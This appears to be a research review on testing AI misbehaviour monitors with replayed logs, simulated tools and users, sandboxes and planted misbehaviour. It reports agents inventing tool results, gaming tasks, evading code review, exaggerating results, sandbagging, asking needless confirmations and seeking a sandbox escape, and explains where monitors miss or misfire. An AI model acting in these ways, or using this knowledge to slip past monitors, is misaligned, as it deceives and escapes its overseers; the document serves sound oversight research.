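Challenging prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties, because no model produced any extremist content in response to them. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was correct in nine of ten and challenging prompts in seven. Deployment simulation still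 did better, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much.

The assumption that nothing changes was harder to beat. Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the registered test did not support the claim that it was more accurate overall (*p* = 0.66). It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error for eight of them. The table shows four of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

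| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common. The forecast for tool results correctly predicted a threefold increase that the previous rate could not have revealed.

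### Separating the environment from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the replay differs from real use in some other way, for example in how its tools work. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, after its release. If *f* is the original forecast, *g* the rate in this second replay and *r* the rate in real use, then

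*r*/*f* = (*r*/*g*) × (*g*/*f*).

The ratio *r*/*g* compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it measures the error from the environment. The ratio *g*/*f* compares two replays that differ only in their starting conversations, so it measures the error from the choice of conversations. The errors can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions.

The largest error from the conversations was a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this mismatch. Tools are a more lasting problem because they depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current content of a website. Browser misuse is probably especially sensitive to how the browser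 works in the replay.

### What a monitor test can borrow

Developers could use the same replays to check whether an environment is suitable for testing a monitor. They would replay the current agent on its own logs and run the monitor on both the original and replayed transcripts. The agent, tasks and monitor are the same, so if the monitor flags 0.3% of the originals and 0.9% of the replays, the environment is probably responsible. This comparison doesn't require labeled transcripts. If the rates match, the developers can replay the logs with the next agent to estimate how often the monitor will flag it after release.

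The forecasts also help to predict precision. When misbehaviour is rare, precision is nearly proportional to the rate of misbehaviour, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 puts the predicted precision off by almost the same factor. But none of this shows how much misbehaviour a monitor misses.

Agreement between forecast and outcome shows that the measurement is consistent, but not that the labels are correct, because the same AI graders labelled both sides. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 50 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader finds 60% of those cases but also wrongly labels five other replies. The measured rate would be 35 per 100,000 in both the replay and real use, although the true rate is 50. The evidence for the labels comes from OpenAI's separate validation of its graders for earlier safety reports. Any monitor test that uses one AI judge for both simulated and real transcripts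 has the same limitation.

### Simulating the tools behind real coding sessions

Replaying an agent's work requires tools, whereas chat replies can often be replayed without them. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, run programs or contact other services. By the time of the replay, those files, programs and services have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

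Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The sessions were a random sample of those for which the complete state of the code was available. The tool simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original session. If the new agent made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including failures such as a service being briefly unavailable.
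- It had a copy of the codebase from the time of the session and could run commands in it, as long as they needed no network access.
- It could look up real tool calls and responses from other sessions to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- It could read from network services and connected applications, but not change anything in them.

A discriminator then saw the real start of a session followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The realism win rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested on its own also raised the rate.

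The 49.5% is less conclusive than it looks. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's prompts to make the simulations more convincing and the discriminator's prompts to make it better at spotting them. This makes the discriminator harder to fool than a fixed one, but the simulator could still have learned to avoid only the clues that this discriminator notices. A discriminator not used in the tuning might do better. The real endings also came from a different agent (GPT-5.4) than the simulated ones (GPT-5.5), so the discriminator may have been judging the agents' styles as well as the tools.

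The simulator is probably least realistic when the agent misbehaves, which is when a monitor test most needs realism. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path. If the old agent fixed a bug and the new one starts copying customer records to an outside server, the original session contains nothing similar, and the simulator has to invent more. A win rate averaged over mostly ordinary work would hardly change even if every simulated data theft looked fake, so evaluators should calculate the win rate separately for sessions in which the agent misbehaves.

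Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in replayed and real sessions is a further check. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars.

### Whether the model notices the replay

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations that it had produced and had it classify each one as real use or an evaluation.

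| Source | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The detector's balanced accuracy at distinguishing replays from real use was 49.9%, no better than chance. It recognised the traditional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also appeared to misclassify some real conversations as tests because users were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

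These figures come from ChatGPT conversations, most of which involve far less tool use than agent work. The replay also changes only the last reply, so the detector's input was a real conversation with one new message at the end. In a long replayed coding session, every tool call adds simulated material, which gives the agent more chances to notice something odd.

### A public substitute for private logs

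Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

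GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in deployment, which is surprisingly good for old data made up mostly of short conversations. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and knew that their conversations would be published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and that in 3% the user only says hello.

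The substitute works much less well for agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified the six behaviours most related to agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. In their analysis of five models, the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Researchers testing agent monitors should therefore not expect WildChat's average error to apply.

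Records of real agent work would be a better starting point. *SWE-chat* is a growing public collection of 6,000 coding sessions by open-source developers, with 355,000 tool calls. It would need to be validated against a company's private logs, as WildChat was. Open-source developers work on public code, so their sessions may contain little of the confidential data and internal administration that a company's monitor must handle.

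### What disappears when experts choose the files

Even when every document in a test comes from a real company, someone has to choose which ones to include. Hua and Lian (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *WorkWorlds*. They recreated a pharmaceutical company from records that a real one had donated, which they first rewrote so that nothing matched a real product or person. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also selected the files an agent would need for each task, as the builders of most benchmarks do.

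Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did the tasks both with the files the experts had selected and with every file the responsible employee could have seen. The experts typically chose nine files, while some employees had access to 775.

| | Files chosen by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Necessary evidence found | 90.4% | 72.8% |
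| Criteria passed when the evidence was found | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |
| Tool calls per run | 23.2 | 34.1 |

Once the agents had found the evidence, they did about equally well with or without the additional files (third row). This suggests that the experts' selections helped by saving the agents the search, and that the additional files did not confuse them. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in criteria passed runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task also changed the pass rate, by 6.6 points on average.

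Hua and Lian tested agents rather than monitors, but a monitor reads the agent's search as part of the transcript. An agent looking for a stability report among 775 files will open irrelevant folders, and some may contain sensitive-looking material, such as a complaint about a supplier. In an environment with nine relevant files, almost everything the agent opens is obviously connected to the task. A monitor that treats unexplained file access as suspicious would raise few false alarms there, but perhaps many in the environment with 775 files.

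A longer search makes a false alarm more likely, even if the extra calls look no more suspicious than the rest. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of tool calls, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 8.9% of runs with 23.2 calls and 12.8% of runs with 34.1.

Honest failures are also more common in the full company. Out of 864 attempts in each setting, agents failed a criterion without having read the necessary evidence 175 times in the full company and 63 times with the experts' files. An agent that submits a confident report without having found the key document may be careless rather than deceptive, but a monitor for misreported work could easily flag it. Tests with preselected files contain fewer of these difficult benign cases.

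Selection could also distort the detection rate. An agent that opens the payroll file stands out more if it has only nine other files to read than if it has already looked through dozens of unrelated folders. Evaluators could measure both effects by running a monitor on transcripts from the two kinds of environment.

### Planting misbehaviour in real work

Real logs contain too few known cases of serious misbehaviour to estimate a detection rate. A developer can instead combine real benign transcripts with cases made for the test, much as Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the DARPA data. Anthropic did this on a very small scale when it inserted five transcripts into a day's traffic. With this method, the developer can measure the false alarm rate on real work and has to simulate only the misbehaviour.

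If evaluators insert complete simulated transcripts among real ones, a monitor can score well by telling simulated from real. Planting the misbehaviour inside real transcripts makes this harder, because even the transcripts with misbehaviour are then mostly real. Ivanov and Africa's LURE, a method for testing agents, could provide such transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues say that LURE replays records of real agent work and adds a test prompt at the end, which makes the tests nearly as realistic as genuine conversations. In OpenAI's replays the last user message is also real, whereas in LURE the evaluators choose it and can create an opportunity to misbehave that the logs may not contain.

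The point where the real record ends and the test begins may still be visible. If an agent has spent an hour repairing a billing system, a message about an unrelated security key might seem out of place. The writing style can also change. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had a different model rewrite them. However many messages they replaced, the choice of original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the results appeared to AI judges. The earlier messages kept their original style, so a transcript with a planted ending can visibly be the work of two models.

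When evaluators add misbehaviour to a real transcript by having a model write a new ending, a monitor could learn to flag the switch to the new text instead of the misbehaviour. To check for this, they can have the same model use the same method to write new endings without misbehaviour for some benign transcripts. If the monitor scores these higher than untouched transcripts, the switch is raising the scores. Evaluators should then calculate the detection rate by comparing the two groups with new endings, and the false alarm rate from the untouched transcripts.

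Joins can also create contradictions. If evaluators insert into the middle of a real transcript a command that deletes a folder, the agent may still read a file from that folder ten steps later. They can avoid this by ending the transcript after the inserted command, but then the misbehaviour always comes last. This probably makes it easier to find, since benign activity after an attack lowered the detection rate of Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor. Evaluators can instead let the agent continue with a tool simulator, which keeps the record consistent but makes more of it artificial.

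### Real logs are not all benign

A developer who labels all the real transcripts "benign" will get some of the labels wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research group Transluce, used an AI judge to search 8,600 real coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat. In 1.9% of sessions, the study found severe cases of agents evading checks on their work, for example by merging code without the required review. In 1.8%, agents severely exaggerated what they had achieved. Almost half of the severe evasions came from a single user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules, so the rate could be very different elsewhere.

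Even transcripts that evaluators have screened can contain misbehaviour. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 8,229 agent runs that METR presumed to be benign because it had neither provoked nor detected the behaviours it was looking for. Nobody reviewed these runs by hand, but METR expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong, based on a smaller set that people did review. The runs come from assigned tasks rather than deployment, but a company that screens its logs in a similar way could have the same problem.

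Suppose 190 of 10,000 real sessions contain severe evasion, and a monitor catches 152 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other sessions. Counting all 201 flags as false alarms would make the false alarm rate look four times as high as it is.

Reading the 201 flagged transcripts corrects this and takes little effort. The 38 cases that the monitor missed would remain in the "benign" group, but they would barely affect the false alarm rate because they only make the group slightly larger. They matter more for the detection rate, because a developer who calculates it from the planted cases alone never learns about them, and they may be subtler than anything the evaluators thought to plant.

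The 152 justified flags are useful for the next test because they are real examples of misbehaviour, although they include only misbehaviour the monitor could already detect.

### Privacy and ageing

Privacy rules limit which real records a test can contain. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, Codex, all API traffic, and conversations from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. They also left out conversations with attached files because of technical limitations. They caution that their rates mainly represent the remaining conversations. A test built from such a selection might contain no company contracts or customer records, the kind of material that could make honest work look suspicious to a monitor.

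Evaluators also have to redact the planted steps the same way as the real ones, or a monitor could recognise the planted steps by their unredacted names. Even with redaction, other researchers may be unable to repeat the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues published the WildChat conversations they used for comparison, but not the Claude Code sessions, because the people who donated those had agreed only to internal use.

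Records also go out of date as the work and the agents change. In the ChatGPT data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Because of this variation, Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations instead of conversations from a longer period. A monitor's false alarm rate measured in March may be wrong by June, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

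Replaying old logs with a new agent updates only the agent's part. The requests still come from people who were working with an older agent and asked for things they thought it could do. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of its long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had all missed. In one case, the model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. Logs of agents that worked for ten minutes at a time may contain no similar situation.

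Tests built from logs can't reliably measure very rare failures, even if the logs are recent. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and correcting for this afterwards. That would make rare failures easier to find, but only if the situations that cause them already occur in the logs.

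## Whether results from simulated activity hold in other settings

Because logs contain so few serious failures, developers have to choose and tune monitors on simulated ones. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* provides the most direct test of this approach. The researchers picked monitors using only simulated transcripts, then scored them on transcripts from working sandboxes.

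The simulated transcripts came from STRIDE, where one model writes the whole record, and Gloom, where an agent works with simulated tools. Each supplied 1,000 transcripts, half of them with misbehaviour. STRIDE draws on 77 settings, 14 of them openly futuristic, such as one with a brain implant that turns the wearer's thoughts into emails. A discriminator rated each draft's realism from 1 to 10, and the generator revised the draft until it scored at least 7, usually within four rounds.

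The 7,500 test transcripts came from five ControlArena settings in which agents ran real code. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had completed its harmful task, if it had one. The monitors read the requests, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the agent's reasoning.

The researchers chose monitors by testing all 45 combinations of 15 prompts and three language models on the simulated transcripts. They kept the best combination for STRIDE and the best for Gloom. Frontier models wrote 12 of the prompts from a definition of the misbehaviour, and the researchers wrote the other three. More simulated data would probably not have changed the choice, because the ranking of prompts settled at about 1,000 transcripts in a preliminary study.

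### Partial AUROC

The area under the whole ROC curve gives a monitor credit for doing well at false alarm rates that nobody would accept. The researchers therefore used the partial area under the ROC curve (partial AUROC), which covers only false alarm rates up to 20%. If *D*(*F*) is the detection rate at false alarm rate *F*, then

partial AUROC = (1 / 0.20) × ∫ *D*(*F*) d*F*, with *F* running from 0 to 0.20.

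This is the average detection rate over that range. A perfect monitor scores 1. Random scoring has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, so it averages 0.1.

Partial AUROC favours monitors that give graded scores. On simulated transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 0.27 when it answered yes or no, and 0.905 when it gave a score from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no monitor has only one false alarm rate, so a developer who needs a lower one has to ignore some of its flags at random.

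A false alarm limit of 20% is still high, since it would allow 20,000 false alarms a week on 100,000 benign transcripts. False alarm rates below 0.1% make up only 1/200 of the range, so a monitor's performance there can change its partial AUROC by at most 0.005. Two monitors could both have a partial AUROC of 0.86 even if, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, one catches 70% of misbehaviour and the other catches almost none.

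### A simple search worked, and further tuning mostly didn't

In the sandboxes, the monitor chosen on STRIDE had a partial AUROC of 0.866 and the one chosen on Gloom had 0.853. The researchers also compared the worst, median and best prompts from each simulated set in the sandboxes, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor. The STRIDE prompts ranked in the same order as they had on STRIDE. The median Gloom prompt did slightly better than the one that had scored best on Gloom, but the error bars overlapped.

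The researchers then had people study the monitor's mistakes and edit its prompt in up to three rounds, and separately had automated optimisers rewrite it. Improvements to a one-sentence prompt carried over to the sandboxes, but further work on the best prompt from the search mostly brought no improvement there or made the monitor worse. The only significant gain over that prompt came from human editing on STRIDE.

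The likely reason is overfitting, meaning the prompts adapted to quirks of the simulated transcripts instead of to misbehaviour in general. The researchers also repeatedly saw prompt edits that fixed one kind of mistake cause others. For example, if a developer tells a monitor to be more suspicious of deleted files because it missed one attack, the monitor may also flag more honest clean-up work.

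The highest sandbox score in the main experiment was 0.895, for a prompt that people had refined on Gloom, starting from the one-sentence version. This is weak evidence that their approach is the best, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck.

Training a monitor's weights did not help much more than searching over prompts. In a pilot with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, searching over the 15 prompts raised the partial AUROC by 0.19. Training on all 2,000 simulated transcripts instead gave a partial AUROC of 0.907, which is within the search's 95% confidence interval of 0.897 to 0.917. At higher learning rates, the model fitted its training labels much more closely, but its partial AUROC on held-out simulated transcripts fell sharply. Every training label was either 1 or 10, and at the highest rate the model eventually gave about 87% of the held-out transcripts one of those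 two scores, which left few of the intermediate scores that a developer needs to choose a threshold.

The pilot also shows how much the results varied between sandboxes.

| Setting | Untuned prompt | Best prompt from search | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench (command line) | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo (office tools) | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code (cloud configuration) | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
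| RogueEval (code for running or evaluating models) | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| SHADE-Arena (emails, calendars and documents) | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

The pilot left out transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens, including 45% of those from SHADE-Arena, so its scores are probably too high and not comparable with those in the main experiment. Even so, the choice of sandbox mattered far more than the choice between searching and training. A developer can't know which row's results to expect in deployment, and an average that gives the five settings equal weight doesn't show which.

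### How closely the simulation has to match

The two simulators produced very different transcripts. The median STRIDE transcript has 12 turns, about 4,500 tokens and one tool call per agent message. The median Gloom transcript has 10 turns, about 21,800 tokens and 2.6 tool calls per message. Misbehaviour in STRIDE is usually confined to a few calls, while in Gloom it is more often spread over many steps. The sandbox transcripts varied more in length than those from either simulator, from very short to very long.

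A simple classifier could probably tell the two simulated sets apart by length and number of tool calls, yet the monitors chosen on them did about equally well. Developers therefore don't seem to need a close statistical match to pick a good monitor from a short list. The evidence is limited because both searches chose from the same 45 candidates, and both simulators used the same definition of misbehaviour. The researchers had also checked that the harmful tasks in the sandboxes fitted this definition. A simulator based on a different definition might have led them to a worse monitor, even if its transcripts were the right length.

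Tuning on sandbox transcripts instead of simulated ones did not produce a better monitor. The researchers used 1,000 sandbox transcripts that were not in the test set. After a search and one round of human editing, the monitor's partial AUROC was 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83). They conclude that the mismatch between simulated and sandbox transcripts is not the only thing limiting the monitors.

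This monitor did worse than both of those chosen on simulated data, which is odd because a search over the same 45 candidates on sandbox transcripts should have found one about as good. The researchers note that they tuned it only to a limited extent and used transcripts from only some of the five settings. The 0.81 is therefore poor evidence that simulated data is better for tuning, but it suggests that more realistic data won't automatically produce a better monitor.

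### Rankings carried over, but thresholds went untested

A monitor with a high partial AUROC scores most misbehaving transcripts above most benign ones. Prompts that ranked high by this measure on simulated data mostly ranked high in the sandboxes too. The researchers did not report whether a threshold chosen on simulated transcripts gives the same error rates in a sandbox. This can't be determined from partial AUROC, which depends only on how the sandbox transcripts score relative to each other.

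Setting a threshold may be difficult in any case, because whole-number scores from 1 to 10 allow only a few possible thresholds. If 0.5% of benign transcripts score 10, no threshold gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

False alarms can rise sharply when a monitor meets an unfamiliar kind of work. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, which are models prompted to read agent transcripts and look for faults in the test itself. They developed the scanners partly on transcripts with planted faults, then scored them only on natural transcripts that people had labelled. One scanner, which checks whether the agent had access to answers it shouldn't have seen, wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that was not in the development data. This is probably because agents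 in CVE-Bench are supposed to look for information that is off limits. Although these scanners look for faulty tests rather than misbehaviour, a misbehaviour monitor could easily make the same mistake with a company's security team.

The sandbox test also differs from deployment. The researchers told the agents to misbehave and dropped about 49% of the runs with a harmful task because the agent hadn't completed it. Half of the test transcripts contained misbehaviour, so a monitor's precision on them would be far higher than in deployment. The researchers call their test data "semi-realistic" and did not test the monitors on any real deployment.

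Simulations that imitate a particular deployment may be more useful. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) found that simulated transcripts from the deployment under test helped monitors detect misbehaviour in transcripts of actions that were actually executed, although they used a benchmark in place of a real deployment.

### Natural and prompted misbehaviour

Agents told to misbehave may do so differently from agents that misbehave unprompted. METR's MALT dataset, published in October 2025, contains transcripts of both kinds. In 103 of them, agents cheated on software and research tasks unprompted. Another 1,505 come from agents instructed to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing a task badly or not at all. METR found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe.

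At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. A company that monitors all its agents would need a much lower rate, and METR says monitors have significant room for improvement at such rates.

The monitors performed better on natural misbehaviour than on prompted misbehaviour, but this may be because the natural examples were cheating and the prompted ones were sandbagging. Cheating leaves evidence in the code that an agent writes, while some sandbagging appears only in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the monitors noticeably reduced their performance on sandbagging but made little difference for cheating. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour, but METR had little success in prompting models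 to cheat.

Prompted cases probably make detection rates look too high, because METR describes many of them as obvious. The natural cases have a similar bias. METR found them by looking for unusually high or low scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using AI classifiers. All three methods could easily have missed an agent that cheated quietly and got an ordinary score. There are also only 103 natural cases. If the 87% refers to all of them, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%.

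Some features of MALT instead lower the measured accuracy of monitors. METR labelled attempts as well as successes, and attempts that leave no visible trace lower any monitor's detection rate. METR also put little effort into improving the monitors' prompts. It still warns that the dataset may overestimate accuracy, and its monitors missed a few blatant cases of cheating that METR found by other means.

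Agents instructed to sandbag often mentioned those instructions in their reasoning, which would have revealed the label, so METR had another model remove the mentions. METR also ran the same editing step on the natural and benign transcripts so that signs of editing wouldn't distinguish the groups. Other evaluators could copy this precaution. However, all the prompted sandbagging came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a monitor trained on MALT could still learn to associate that model's style with misbehaviour.

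### Simulated customers and real ones

The simulated people in a test can be unrealistic too. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied the shop tasks in τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer and an agent handles the request. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

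They then replaced the simulated customers with people. They used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, from none to all five. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, which it had never completed with simulated customers. It succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

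These errors nearly cancel out in the average. The six levels average 50% by design, and the agent's success rate with the American participants was 45.2%, about five points lower. But the typical gap at a given level was 15.1 points. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have greatly overestimated the simulation's accuracy.

Part of this pattern may come from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. A task with a 20% success rate fails five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the hardest level were probably possible with simulated customers too. Likewise, some of the high success rates over five runs were probably due to luck. Even a perfect simulation would therefore seem too pessimistic about hard tasks and too optimistic about easier ones.

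In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a less noisy measure, the agent's average success across many simulated customers. They had 451 people attempt all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

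For simulated customers, sounding human and producing accurate results were separate abilities. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, close to the 8.1-point difference between two groups of people. But GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for resembling people's communication style, compared with 87.4 for another group of people. HumanLike-7B, a model trained to behave more like a human, scored only slightly higher on style, and its success-rate error was 22.0 points, the largest of the 16 simulators in the main comparison.

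Seshadri and colleagues found that conversations with simulated and real customers had similar numbers of turns, actions and words per turn, but failed for different reasons. When they examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real ones. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a typical gap between simulated and real results of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

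Neither study tested a monitor, so a nine-point change in an agent's success rate can't be used to estimate how much a monitor's error rates would change. Many monitor tests also include little or no conversation with a user. But if a monitor reads the user's messages, unrealistic users could affect its results. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the monitor had wrongly concluded that the user consented in most of the real misses that the company examined. If a simulated user says at the start exactly what is allowed, the monitor has little opportunity to make this mistake, so the measured detection rate may be too high. A simulated user who never complains could make the measured rate too low, because a real user's objection can alert the monitor to a problem.

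Evaluators can check whether results from simulated activity hold in other settings by running the same tasks with several user simulators and comparing the monitor's error rates. If the rates vary a lot, at least some of the simulators are wrong. Similar rates don't rule out a fault that all the simulators share, such as excessive politeness.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies scored the same monitors on simulations of increasing realism and then on real logs with carefully checked labels. Such an experiment could show how much each improvement in realism reduces the error in a monitor test. It would need transcripts from several sources:

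- a model that writes each transcript from start to finish
- an agent with a tool simulator that has only general instructions
- an agent with a tool simulator that can consult the company's real codebase and past records
- an agent in a working sandbox
- real logs from the same company

The agent model, the mix of tasks and the kinds of misbehaviour should be as similar as possible across all five. Otherwise the comparison would have the same problem as MALT, where natural and prompted cases also differ in what the agents did. Evaluators would also measure each simulation's realism win rate to find out whether it predicts the error in the monitors' results.

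They would then run at least 15 monitors, with different prompts and underlying models, on every set. With 15 monitors, Kendall's rank correlation has to be at least about 0.39 to be distinguishable from chance, and with fewer monitors it would have to be higher. For each monitor, the evaluators would use the simulated benign transcripts to fix a threshold before anyone opened the real logs. They could then compare the simulated and real results on the ranking of the monitors and on each monitor's false alarm rate and detection rate at its threshold.

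The real detection rate would be the hardest to measure. Mohl and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 confirmed cases to measure a scanner's detection rate to within about 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contain a case, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe exaggeration of results in 1.8% of sessions in the public SWE-chat collection. At that rate, people would have to read about 5,600.

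A stratified audit takes less work. The auditors read most of the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, then weight each one by the number of transcripts it represents. Suppose 10,000 real transcripts include 180 cases, and the monitor flags 600 transcripts, including 140 of the cases. The auditors read all 600, plus 1,000 of the 9,400 unflagged transcripts, and find four more cases. Each of the four represents 9.4 transcripts, so the auditors estimate that the monitor missed about 38 cases and caught about 79% of the total, close to the true figure of 78%.

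However, the estimate depends on only four transcripts. Its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 93%, even though the auditors have read 1,600 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues similarly struggled to reach 100 confirmed cases, even with a stratified audit, and one scanner's detection rate of 74% had an interval of 42% to 100%. Auditors can narrow the interval by reading more of the unflagged transcripts that score just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably most common.

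Comparing two monitors' detection rates is much easier than measuring either rate, because it doesn't require knowing how many cases both missed. If one monitor catches 120 confirmed cases and another catches 90 in the same logs, the first has a detection rate one third higher, whatever the total. Auditors only have to read the transcripts that at least one monitor flagged. A company could therefore test whether monitor rankings carry over from simulation long before it has enough data to test whether detection rates do.

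The auditors should not see the monitors' scores or explanations. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output for the test set, which may have made agreement between them look better than it was. For the same reason, the experiment can't rely on an AI judge to label the real logs, though one could suggest extra transcripts for people to read.

Even a large version of this experiment would cover only misbehaviour common enough to appear in the logs, such as exaggerated results and skipped reviews. To test whether the conclusions extend further, the evaluators could use exaggerated results to decide how realistic the simulation has to be, then check whether a simulation that realistic predicts the detection rate for skipped reviews. If it didn't, they would have little reason to trust its predictions for sabotage, which they couldn't check against the logs.
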